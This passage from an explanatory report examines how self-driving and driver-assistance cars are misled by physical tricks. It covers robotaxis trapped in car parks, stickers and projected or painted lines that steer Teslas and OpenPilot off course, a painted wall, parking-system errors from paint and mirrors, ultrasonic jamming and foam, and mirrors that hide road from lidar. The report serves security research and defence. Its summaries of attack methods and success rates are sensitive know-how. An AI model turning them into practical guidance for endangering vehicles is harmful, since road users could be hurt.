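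That car was trapped without making a lasting fallback stop, perhaps because the lower planning layers could always find an acceptable path across the open tarmac while the route layer kept choosing an exit it could not use. If so, a rule that triggers only when no path remains would never have applied. A planner would also need to detect that the car was driving without getting anywhere.

Mike Johns had a similar ride in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 9 December 2024. His Waymo circled a car park on the way to the airport, and he filmed himself asking a support agent whether someone had hacked it. Waymo confirmed the date and the circling to FOX Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*. The company said that the delay was just over five minutes, that its support team stopped the circling, and that a later software update fixed the fault.

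Other details come only from Johns. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reported that he counted eight circles and suspected the agent was a bot because she avoided his questions. He first wrote that he had missed his flight and later corrected this to say he had nearly missed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). No evidence of hacking has emerged. The agent mentioned a possible "routing issue" and told him she had no option to control the car. Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked whether the update had fixed only that location or a wider routing fault, according to an article reposted in Kowatek Blog's *I’m getting dizzy*.

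The Atlanta case is closer to the mechanism that a physical trick would exploit. Attack of the Fanboy reported in November 2026 that the car was leaving a car park through an exit with a height bar and a row of hanging chains when it stopped halfway through a three-point turn. The passenger, Lou Pizzichillo, joked that the chains "were kind of scary". The support agent couldn't get the car to detect a way out and said he would bring in another specialist.

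Pizzichillo's explanation is plausible. Chains at windscreen height are solid objects in the car's path, and a planner that marks the space they fill as occupied would treat the exit as closed, though a human driver knows that they swing aside. The car might then have turned to find another way. But this is an inference from a video, and the outlet could not verify Waymo's side. The car may have stopped mid-turn for another reason, such as the structures on either side of the road.

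Wan and colleagues described an earlier Waymo video in which traffic cones that did not block the road held up a car for more than ten minutes. The car's screen showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but said they could not be certain. Remote staff intervened twice and made matters worse, and a roadside team had to come.

Passengers can also misjudge what remote staff did. During flash floods in Atlanta in May 2026, a newspaper videographer, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times in one Waymo. She said an agent had twice reversed the car, once "manually", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo had told Markey three months earlier that it never used remote driving. The agent may have suggested a reversing path that the car then drove itself, which would fit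 both accounts. Waymo confirmed that one car in the city had needed recovery and "a handful" of others had been held up.

One agent can help a single stranded car in a few minutes, but when the same problem confuses many cars at once, there aren't enough agents. This happened in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in a day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person first, and they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they would proceed "more decisively".

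Stopped cars also block other cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, and that software that treats each car separately may struggle to release them in the right order. Three Waymos got stuck in a similar way on a narrow San Francisco street after two of them touched, according to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*. Someone who appeared to be a Waymo technician had to get into one car and move it before another could leave.

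Sometimes the nearest person available to move a stopped car is not a company employee. In *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, DeLatte (2026) reported on body-camera footage of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion.

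## False lane lines and painted scenes that mislead cameras

A false lane line can make a car leave its lane at normal speed, unlike an obstacle that makes it stop. Most research on false lines concerns lane centring, the driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, because it usually locates the lane with a camera alone.

### From pixels to a steering command

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical lane-centering system works. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network picks out points that probably lie on lane lines. Many networks also use earlier images, since lane lines barely change from one frame to the next. The software then fits a smooth curve to the points on each side and plots a path midway between the two curves. A controller calculates the steering angle that keeps the car on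 that path.

Because the path runs midway, an error in one line shifts the path by half as much. If the software places the left line a metre too far left, the path moves half a metre to the left and stays there. An error in the direction of the lane is worse, because the drift keeps growing. A car travelling at speed v with a heading error θ moves sideways at a speed of

v × sin θ.

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), a car whose heading is off by 1 degree drifts sideways by about 0.35 metres every second (20 × 0.0175). Sato and colleagues calculate that a car in the middle of its lane reaches the lane line after drifting 0.735 metres on an American motorway and 0.285 metres on a local road. At that rate, the car would reach the line in about 2.1 seconds on the motorway and 0.8 seconds on the local road. Both times are shorter than the 2.5 seconds the researchers assume an average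 driver needs to react to a hazard.

If the false line bends, the car turns to follow it and the heading error itself grows. On a curve of radius R, the sideways distance after t seconds is roughly

v²t² / 2R.

A driver would hardly notice a bend with a radius of 500 metres, but a car following it at 20 metres per second is 0.4 metres off course after one second and 1.6 metres after two.

The next image usually corrects the error before any of this happens. The car also limits how quickly its steering angle can change. In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the limit was a quarter of a degree every hundredth of a second, so a single bad image could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at about 72 kilometres an hour. A false line therefore has to mislead the system in successive images, even as the car's drift changes the camera's view of the line.

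### Stickers and projected lines on Teslas

The best-known demonstration on a car that people could buy is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab used three small stickers on the road to send a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane. It had first found that Autopilot coped well with broken or partly hidden lines, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. But software that can follow a badly worn line needs very little evidence to detect one, so it can also mistake stickers for a line.

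In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues later explained how the team chose the marks. The researchers found where their own car's computer stored the lane detector's input (the camera image) and output (a picture of the lane). They then added marks to the image digitally, using a program to search for ones that a person would hardly notice but that produced a strong false lane. Designing the stickers took deep access to another car of the same model, but someone laying them needs no access to the target car.

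The road test took place at a crossroads, where the painted lines ahead of the car ended. The Tesla, travelling at more than 40 kilometres an hour with Autopilot steering, followed the false line across the junction, ended up 5.1 metres off course and continued in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues describe one such drive and give no success rate.

Some press reports described the test inaccurately. In *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*, CyberScoop reported that the stickers were placed over existing road markings and attributed the swerve to a firmware flaw that gave outsiders remote control of the steering. Keen Lab had steered a Tesla with a gamepad, but that was a separate finding. The sticker trick worked without hacking the moving car, at a junction with no other lines to compete with the false one. Sato and Chen point out that lane centring is generally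 not designed for such junctions.

Tesla told the lab that the demonstration was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. It confirmed the behaviour to Jing and colleagues but mentioned no plan to change it. The car ran software from 2018, so the result is now dated.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev caused a similar swerve without touching the road surface. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, they projected lane lines that veered across the road, and a Tesla Model X followed them towards oncoming traffic. When they projected the figure of a person instead, the car braked suddenly. This is not a passive trick, because a projector emits light. Jing and colleagues note that it works only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice it.

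The projection experiment is also relevant to painted lines, because driver-assistance systems of this kind had depth sensors as well as cameras. A depth sensor cannot distinguish a false lane line from a real one, since both are flat. A projected person ought to be easier to reject, because a real pedestrian has depth, yet the car braked. The researchers wanted software to check an object's context, the light it reflects and the surface it appears on. They said Mobileye, whose driver-assistance unit they had also tested, told them there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw".

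### Patches disguised as road repairs

Sato and colleagues took on the harder case of a road with intact lane lines. They designed a "Dirty Road Patch", a sheet that looks like an asphalt repair with pale stains on it. The real lines stay visible on the patch. Using complete knowledge of the target software, they computed stains that make the lane detector's curves bend to one side. At each step, the computation also predicts how far the car will have drifted and what its camera will record from there.

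The researchers targeted OpenPilot, a system from Comma.ai that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They inserted a patch into the images from 40 short recordings of real drives in California and tried to push the car left and then right in each, for a total of 80 trials. The car's simulated path left the lane within 2.5 seconds in at least 97.5% of trials, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

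No full-size patch ever lay in front of a moving car. The team had no access to a private test track and did not want to endanger anyone on a public road, so it checked the remaining steps separately:

- Using a printed road at one-twelfth scale, the researchers pointed OpenPilot's own camera at a patch. The software called for 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the predicted 23.4. Without the patch it called for 0.9 degrees to the right.
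- In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.
- On a real Toyota Camry, they fed the errors from the simulator straight into OpenPilot's lane detector. The car struck cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs, and in none of ten runs without the errors.

The Camry runs tested what happens after a patch has fooled the camera, not whether a patch would fool it on a real road. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The automatic emergency brake never activated. Based on the owner's manual, the researchers attribute this to Toyota letting the brake activate only when a collision is extremely likely. That setting avoids the needless stops that Wan and colleagues found in Apollo and Autoware, but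 it also means the brake fails to activate in some real collisions.

In a follow-up, Sato and Chen, with four co-authors, tested what was supposed to be the last safeguard, an attentive driver. Without mentioning attacks, they showed 100 people a series of pictures of a patch coming closer and asked whether they would take over the steering. Even with the most conspicuous stains, fewer than a quarter would have taken over before the patch took effect. With fainter stains, fewer than 15% would have taken over while an average driver still had time to react, about the same as for a clean patch. People looking at pictures online may behave differently from people in a moving car.

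### Drawn lines against optimised patches

A patch of this kind requires inside knowledge and a very large printed sheet, while a line requires only paint. Sato and colleagues therefore tested how well a plain white line would do in the same space. They tried every combination of start and end points on a grid and kept the most successful line for each trial, so the figures for drawn lines show the best that such a line could achieve. Success depended heavily on length:

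| Length of the marked area | Optimised patch | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66.25% | 2.5% |
| 18 metres | 82.5% | 13.75% |
| 24 metres | 90.75% | 31.25% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 53.75% |

A short stray line on a properly marked road hardly affected OpenPilot. The stickers in the Keen Lab demonstration were even shorter, but they worked because nothing else at the junction marked the lane.

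Other lane detectors were more vulnerable to drawn lines. Sato and Chen tested one detector of each of the four main types in 40 simulated trials. A drawn line pushed the car in the intended direction in 30% of trials with the curve-fitting detector, 58% with segmentation, 83% with the row-by-row type and 90% with the anchor-based type. With the last two, the line worked better than a patch designed with full knowledge of the detector. Sato and Chen still regard drawn lines as less effective than patches overall, but consider the weakness more serious because a line is much easier to put on a road.

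Those percentages need caution because even without any trick, the simulated car strayed from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of trials, depending on the detector, so some of the detectors were unreliable to begin with. All four were research models. Sato and Chen doubt it is a coincidence that Tesla and OpenPilot used the two types that resisted drawn lines better, but the test did not include Tesla's own software.

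Since a competition in 2017, researchers have mostly ranked lane detectors by their accuracy on a standard set of road images. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021), an earlier version of the study, showed that these scores do not reflect how well a car resists tricks when it is driving. The curve-fitting detector was the least accurate of the four, at about 89% against roughly 96% for the others, but it was the hardest to mislead.

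### What could overrule a false line

Sato and colleagues tested five standard image filters, including blurring and compression, as defenses against the patch. Strong filtering weakened the trick but also made the car leave its lane on ordinary roads. When they weakened the filters enough to keep normal driving perfect, the patch succeeded in at least 99% of trials. Another option is to train a detector on difficult examples. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of natural effects that mislead lane detectors, reports that such training improved robustness to lighting effects by 3.76%.

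A detailed map made in advance is a more promising check, because a sticker on the road cannot change it. If the map shows a straight lane and the camera detects one that curves left, the software can slow down or alert the driver. Driverless cars commonly use such maps. Sato and colleagues found that driver-assistance systems generally did not, and Tesla had rejected them as impossible to scale. A map also produces false alarms when the car misjudges its own position or when road works have moved the lane.

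Jing and colleagues suggest that the steering software should take account of oncoming vehicles and pedestrians, not just lane lines. A stream of cars heading towards the camera is strong evidence that the lane is for oncoming traffic. This check fails on an empty road, and Sato and colleagues set their trials in those conditions, with at least five seconds of clear road always ahead of the simulated car.

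Lidar can pick out lane lines because paint reflects laser light a little differently from asphalt. Comparing the lidar and camera results might expose a patch whose stains only look like paint. A false line in real road paint would probably pass this check, since both sensors would correctly detect paint.

A second sensor can help more with braking. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a newer version of OpenPilot driving at 50 miles per hour behind other vehicles. They altered the software's estimates by the amounts that earlier patches had shifted them, rather than showing it any patches, so the study measures how well the safeguards work after a trick has succeeded.

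Emergency braking in the simulation depended on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. If the true gap is 20 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, a collision is two seconds away. If a trick makes the camera measure the gap as 50 metres, the calculated time is five seconds, and the brakes may act too late. The researchers therefore found it critical that emergency braking have its own sensor. Steering errors remained hard to counter, though very alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents than average ones.

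### How far laboratory results carry over to cars on sale

Nearly all the success rates so far come from open-source software or research models. The best evidence on whether such results carry over to commercial cars is about road signs, not lane lines. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The team, mostly from the University of California, Irvine, presented it at a security conference in February 2025.

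The researchers chose three published methods for designing stickers that hide a sign from a camera. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two publicly available sign detectors, then tested them on the cars. They used a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign, but not every car could read both, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. A researcher tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. They counted the trick as a success if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

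The stickers never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they hid the stop sign from the same car model every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful methods had transferred to other research detectors less than 20% of the time, so laboratory figures can be too high or too low for a particular car.

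The result does not cover the whole market. Wang and colleagues estimate that it applies to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts all the sales of five brands, when the team had tested one model from each of four. (It named a fifth car to conceal which ones it had tested.)

One likely reason for the low success rate is memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. If a trick succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

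hiding a real sign: pⁿ

creating a false one: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 50% and n = 10, hiding succeeds about 0.1% of the time and faking about 99.9%. Real camera frames are not independent, so these figures are extremes, but faking is clearly easier than hiding. UC Irvine (2025) quotes lead researcher Ningfei Wang as saying that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The trials on the four cars covered only hidden signs.

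Relying on memory poses a different problem with lane lines, because the car steers by them continuously and cannot wait until it has passed them. Software could give less weight to a line that suddenly departs from the lane it detected a few seconds earlier. The car would then be less affected by a short false line, but also slower to follow real lines that shift at road works.

### Newer driving software

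Some newer systems no longer fit lane curves as a separate step. Chen and colleagues explain that OpenPilot now uses neural networks to predict the information needed to plan the car's path directly from camera images, which is called end-to-end driving. Such software can use the whole scene, including kerbs and other vehicles, so a false line may have less influence. But it has no separate lane estimate that engineers could easily compare with a map.

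*Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches against several end-to-end planners, using recorded driving data rather than a physical car. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches mostly caused frontal collisions and did not send the car off the road or into the wrong direction of travel in any of the reported conditions. This differs from what happened to the 2018 Tesla, perhaps because planners trained on human driving seldom generate a path that leaves the road.

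Marks on the road can also affect object-detection software. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed posters that look like ordinary road surface but cause camera-based detectors to report objects that do not exist. They report success in both digital and physical tests. Such a poster could in principle make a camera-only car brake for a phantom obstacle, much as a mirror might make a car with lidar do.

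A false detection does not always change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which tricks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on the complete driving system, because tracking, planning and control compensated for the errors.

Cars that map the road as they drive are also vulnerable. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a low-cost way to disrupt this mapping with subtle interference at the roadside. A map built from a car's cameras is therefore a poorer check on those cameras than one made beforehand.

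Nobody appears to have published a test of false lane lines against a vision-language model in a production car.

### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025 the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot against a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car drove straight through the wall. InsideEVs presented the result as an example of the weakness of relying on cameras alone.

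The video started an argument about Rober's method. He had used Autopilot, not FSD, and had filmed several takes. The lidar company Luminar had supplied the car he compared with the Tesla. Futurism reported that another YouTuber, Kevin Paffrath, claimed that Rober had disengaged Autopilot just before the impact and that Luminar was paying him. Rober responded by posting raw footage.

Later that month Kyle Paul, also a YouTuber, repeated the experiment on a closed course with FSD switched on. Dnistran's *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (2025) reports that Paul began with a Model Y that had Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2. On every attempt the car failed to detect the wall and Paul had to brake hard. In Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*, Paul describes inching forward afterwards, and the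 car registered the wall only when it was almost touching it. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and FSD 13.2.8 displayed the same wall on its screen early and came to a full stop. Paul repeated that run several times with the same result.

Each vehicle gave the same result on every run, and the two results were opposite, but there were only a handful of runs, with one car of each kind on one course. The vehicle model, computer, cameras and software version all differed. The newer cameras capture more detail and FSD 13 processes their images at full resolution, so either could explain the improvement. Rober's test used Autopilot instead of FSD, and his wall was freestanding, while Paul's was held up by a truck. The videos show that some Teslas on the road in 2025 could miss a painted wall and that at least one newer model could detect it, but they don't give a failure rate for either.

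A painted wall is a solid object, so a sensor that measures distance can detect it even if the camera does not. The wall is therefore a better argument for adding such a sensor than a false lane line is. It is also a much less practical trick, because a wall blocks the road whether or not it is painted.

Tesla's software has changed a lot since then. AMCI Testing (2026), an independent car-testing firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD 14.3.4 and found that it kept its lane position well but made several serious navigation errors. The firm tested only in fair weather and reported no trials with false lines or painted walls. Its director, Guy Mangiamele, warned that drivers will supervise the system less closely as it improves. Tesla had relied on that supervision in 2019, when it responded to the Keen Lab stickers by saying that an attentive driver would step in.

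## What paint and reflective surfaces do to self-parking systems

A car that parks itself has to search for painted lines, drive across some of them and stop between others. Stray paint might confuse it, but only if its parking system detects paint, and the earliest systems did not. Mirrors affect cameras and ultrasonic sensors in unrelated ways.

### From the search to the final stop

Heimberger and colleagues describe how a commercial system works. The driver starts a search, and the car measures possible spaces as it passes them. It displays those it classifies as valid, and the driver picks one. The software also has to confirm that the space is clear of objects such as cones, rubbish bins and folding posts. It then calculates a path that ends in the middle of the space, avoids collisions and needs few changes between forward and reverse. The car follows this path, typically at less than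 10 kilometres an hour.

The car keeps measuring the space and its own position as it moves, because the first measurements are imprecise and a pedestrian may step into its path. Emergency braking should start only when a collision would otherwise be unavoidable, perhaps 20 centimetres from the obstacle. If it started farther away, the car would keep braking for the walls and bumpers in any car park. A phantom obstacle at the back of a bay could therefore make the software reject the space, but it would not trigger the emergency brake until the car had almost reached it.

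In the partly automated systems that Heimberger and colleagues describe, the driver has to hold down a switch in the car, on a key fob or on a phone to show they are paying attention. Toyota's *Advanced Park Overview* also tells drivers to watch the car's surroundings, even when parking hands-free.

### Gaps between cars and painted bays

Early systems found spaces with ultrasonic sensors. As the car drove past a row of parked cars, a sensor facing sideways recorded a short distance beside each one and a long distance, or no echo, in between. The length of the gap is the car's speed multiplied by the duration of the long readings. At 2.5 metres per second, for example, 2.4 seconds of long readings indicate a gap of 6 metres.

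Paint is too thin to affect this measurement, so a car with only these sensors would detect neither a painted ring around it nor the markings of a parking bay. *Fisheye-Lens-Camera-based Autonomous Valet Parking System* (Jo, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a car cannot park itself in an empty car park, because there are no neighbouring vehicles to mark the ends of a space. If the neighbouring vehicles are parked crookedly, the car lines up with them.

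Cameras let self-parking systems use painted lines, but stray paint could then cause errors. According to Toyota's 2012 manual for the Prius v, the system detects a bay's white lines when no vehicles stand on either side of it. Toyota also lists road markings among the things that may make the system misidentify the target space. Lexus gives a similar list for its 2012 LS 460. These warnings are good evidence that markings could cause errors in cars on sale at the time, but they do not show how often this happened.

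A more recent detector, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025), uses a trained neural network to find the corners where a bay's lines meet and estimate the directions of the two edges at each corner. It then checks which pairs of corners could form the entrance to a bay. To create a false space, paint would have to supply two convincing corners. A ring has no corners, so it is a poor imitation of a bay, although it might obscure the corners of a real one. The salt circle also depends on a line that the car must not cross, and the detector has no category for such a line.

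Extra paint might matter more at the end of the manoeuvre. In the camera-only system that Jo and colleagues built, the rear camera tracks the gap between the car and the line at the back of the bay, and the car stops when the gap is small enough. Given this design, a false line across the middle of the bay might stop the car early, but the researchers did not test this.

### The flat-ground assumption

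Parking software commonly combines images from four wide-angle cameras into a single view from above. *AVP-SLAM* (2020), a mapping system for car parks, does this by projecting every pixel onto a plane at ground level. *ParkGaussian* (2026) still used this method, training two parking-space detectors on ground-projected images.

Suppose a camera sits at height h and a pixel's line of sight points downwards at an angle φ below the horizontal. The software places whatever the pixel shows at a distance

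x = h / tan φ.

A camera one metre above the ground and a pixel pointing down at 45 degrees give a distance of one metre. This is correct for paint on a level surface. It is wrong for anything that stands up from the ground, because the line of sight passes through the object and meets the ground behind it. A point at height z (lower than the camera) and true distance X ends up at

x = Xh / (h − z).

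With the same camera, the top of a half-metre bollard two metres away appears four metres away in the view from above, so the bollard becomes a streak two metres long. *Developing a Purely Visual Based Obstacle Detection using Inverse Perspective Mapping* (2018) uses this distortion to distinguish toy ducks and a traffic cone from flat markings, which do not stretch in this way.

The assumption also fails on uneven ground. *Surround-view Fisheye Camera Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that views from above contained visible errors wherever the ground was not flat. Toyota tells drivers in a Prius manual not to use the parking system in a sloping or undulating car park. Many systems therefore also measure depth by tracking points from one image to the next as the car moves and calculating each point's position.

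### How a camera would interpret a mirror on the ground

A mirror lying face up shows an upside-down copy of the things around it. To the camera, a lamp at height z appears to be the same distance below the ground. The line of sight to that copy crosses the mirror's surface at

x = Xh / (h + z),

and software that assumes flat ground records a bright mark there. A ceiling light 2.5 metres above the floor and 3.5 metres ahead of a one-metre-high camera would become a mark on the floor one metre away. A long fluorescent tube could become a white line.

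This is a deduction from the geometry. No research paper appears to describe a trial of a ground mirror or painted circle on a parking system that people can buy. The closest evidence comes from shiny floors and wet roads.

Zhang and colleagues show a case from an underground garage in which floor reflections contributed to errors, and explain that the detector can mistake such reflections for the lines of a bay. They also measured average precision, a score that rises when the detector finds more real bays and falls when it reports false ones. The detector scored 71.07% in rain and 86.68% in dimly lit indoor car parks. Outdoor daylight scenes are a fairer comparison with rain, and there it scored 78.99%, about eight points higher. Reflections may not account for all of that difference, because rain also reduces contrast and hides parts of the lines.

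Jo and colleagues tested their system on a scaled-down vehicle with markings reduced to match. The system recognised 70% of direction arrows on an indoor floor with glare and 80% to 90% at three outdoor sites. The researchers suspect the glare interfered with edge detection. The vehicle also parked successfully less often indoors (62.5% of attempts) than outdoors (75%), but they attribute the failures to poor estimates of scale. Toyota's 2012 list of possible causes of error also includes puddles and wet roads that reflect light.

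The most direct study of cameras and mirror-like floors used an indoor robot. Xue, Chang and colleagues (2024) found in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* that existing image-recognition programs mistook the reflections of a plant and a gate for obstacles and missed real objects on the floor. A car with the same weakness could reject an empty bay because of a reflected pillar or miss a low post among the reflections.

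Their remedy relies on movement. When a vehicle drives forward by a distance s, a painted mark directly ahead comes closer by s. A reflected lamp, placed on the ground by the formula above, comes closer by only

s × h / (h + z).

In the ceiling-light example, when the car drives 50 centimetres, a painted line gets 50 centimetres closer but the false line gets only about 14 centimetres closer. Xue and colleagues' program uses this difference to tell whether a point is above, on or below the floor. A point that seems to be below the floor is probably a reflection. The program found 77% of the obstacles, compared with 62% for the earlier method it was based on, and reduced false detections from about 3.5 to 1.9 per image.

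The robot calculated its movement from its wheels because reflections could have distorted a calculation from the images. Cars measure wheel speed too, so a parking system could run a similar check, but only while the car was moving. The check would not reject the mirror's outline, because the mirror's edges lie on the ground and move through the image exactly as paint does. A mirror in the open would mostly reflect the sky, so it might look like a pale patch with sharp borders. It is unknown whether a parking-space detector would treat those borders as lines.

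A mirror could also leave the software without evidence that the ground is clear. Heimberger and colleagues explain that when a camera system locates a feature on the road surface, it can treat the area between the car and that feature as clear. A clean mirror has few features of its own, so a cautious system might leave the area marked as unknown and not drive into it, unless its ultrasonic sensors showed that the way was clear.

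### Why a mirror is nothing special to ultrasound

An ultrasonic sensor cannot register a reflected image, because it measures only how long an echo takes to return. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second at room temperature, so an echo after 5.83 milliseconds means an object is one metre away. Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explain why the sensor also has a minimum range. It transmits for about 0.3 milliseconds and then keeps vibrating for another 0.7. It can't detect an echo during that millisecond, so it can miss an object closer than roughly 17 centimetres.

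The researchers measured the sensors on several cars and found that they worked at close to 50 kilohertz. At that frequency the wavelength is

343 / 50,000 = 0.0069 metres,

or about 7 millimetres. A surface reflects a wave like a mirror when its bumps are much smaller than the wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength roughly ten thousand times shorter, so only a highly polished surface can reflect a clear image. For ultrasound, a smooth door, a sheet of plywood or a plastic sign is already a mirror. A reflective coating on the panel would make no difference.

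A hard panel facing the sensor returns a strong echo, and the car correctly detects an obstacle. Tilting the panel by 10 degrees turns the reflected sound by 20 degrees, so the main echo may miss the sensor. *SoundFence* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) says that when no echo arrives within a fixed time, the sensor registers nothing nearby. The car could therefore miss a tilted panel and hit it at low speed, rather than be trapped by it. The panel's edges would still scatter some sound, though, and another sensor in the bumper might pick up the deflected echo.

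A mirror lying flat is too low to be an obstacle. Sound that hits it at a shallow angle mostly bounces away from the car, as it would from smooth concrete, so the ultrasonic sensors would not trigger a stop.

### Experiments with foam, blankets and ultrasound

Soft materials can also suppress an echo. Yan, Xu and Liu covered obstacles with sound-absorbing foam and found that it removed most of the returning sound, enough to hide an object or a person from the sensors. This was the only passive method in their study, and they reported no success rate for it. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) cites another experiment by Lim and colleagues in which foam hid an obstacle.

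Lou and colleagues later held a blanket about 20 centimetres from three inexpensive sensors. The blanket absorbed the signal from two, but the third, a weatherproof model, still received an echo. None of the three was an automotive part, but sensors on cars also have to withstand the weather, so the third result may be more relevant.

In their better-known experiments, Yan, Xu and Liu used a device that emitted its own ultrasound. Continuous noise from the device made obstacles disappear from the parking displays of cars from Audi, Volkswagen, Tesla and Ford. The noise also made a Tesla Model S drive into obstacles while it was parking itself or moving in Summon mode, which lets a driver call the car from outside. The device had to be within about a metre of the car.

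The cause was how the sensors were designed to handle noise. Some of the standalone sensors tested registered the noise as an object almost touching them, which would stop a car. Others raised their detection threshold to filter out background noise, which left the real echo too weak to detect. The tested cars appeared to use the second approach, which avoids needless stops but lets the noise hide real obstacles.

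The team also sent false echoes to create phantom obstacles. A false echo has to arrive before the real one, because the sensor uses only the first. That left a window of at most 11.7 milliseconds, while a car might wait 100 milliseconds or more between pulses. The researchers therefore transmitted every few milliseconds, which usually made the displayed distance change at random. Futurism's *Tesla Hacked* reported that the equipment cost no more than $40 and that a phantom obstacle could keep a Tesla from parking. Xu nevertheless said that only highly motivated attackers with a budget could carry out this type of attack.

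Lou and colleagues developed a defence that randomly varies the interval between pulses. A false echo doesn't shift with the pulses as a real one does, so it arrives at the wrong moment and makes the reading jump. The method detected more than 95% of abnormal readings in tests on commercial sensors. It wouldn't help against foam, which adds no false signal to detect.

The Tesla results are now mainly of historical interest, because the company has stopped fitting the ultrasonic sensors that noise and sound-absorbing foam interfere with. Its newer cars park with cameras alone, so they can't use ultrasonic sensors to check a misleading reflection. No research paper appears to have tested Tesla's camera-only parking with such a reflection.

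### A parking attempt that ended in the road

Parking software can also fail without any trick. *Watch This SUV Fail at Auto Park and Drive Away Without Owner* (Braga, 2024) describes security footage from China of a driver getting out of a Li Auto L9 SUV and walking away while it tried to park. The car inched backwards and forwards for about 45 seconds without lining up with a space. After a short pause, it drove slowly out into the road.

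The empty car avoided a small truck but then blocked the road, facing the wrong way. It nearly hit a hatchback while reversing, and scooters went onto the pavement to get past. The owner eventually got back in, and nobody was hurt. A failed parking attempt can therefore end with the car driving away instead of making a fallback stop, which is more dangerous when the person responsible has stopped watching.

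Braga mentions white boxes painted on the ground and suggests that the unpainted area may have been a garage entrance or a pedestrian walkway. The footage comes from a single outside camera and doesn't show what the car's software detected, so an error in measuring the space or planning the path is as plausible a cause as the boxes.

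## Mirror sheets lying on the road and what lidar makes of them

A mirror lying on the road is too flat for ultrasonic sensors to register as an obstacle, but it can deflect lidar pulses. This usually makes a patch of road disappear from the point cloud. If the deflected pulses hit something and come back, they also add points that appear to lie below the road. Most of the research concerns the missing patch, because some object detectors report a car there.

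### How a mirror makes a hole

Take a lidar 1.73 metres above a level road, with a mirror 10 metres ahead. A pulse aimed at the mirror slopes downwards at an angle φ, where

tan φ = 1.73 / 10 = 0.173,

so φ is about 10 degrees. Instead of scattering the pulse as dry asphalt would, the mirror sends almost all of it onwards, rising at the same angle, so the pulse gains about 17 centimetres of height with every metre. Twenty metres past the mirror, it is already about 3.5 metres up. On an open road it hits nothing within range, and the lidar records no point in that direction.

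A real car also leaves a hole in the point cloud, known as a shadow, because its body blocks the pulses that would have reached the road under and behind it. But the sensor still records points from the side of the car facing it. A mirror leaves a similar hole without those points. A person studying the point cloud might notice that the car's body was missing, but whether software does depends on how it learned to recognise cars.

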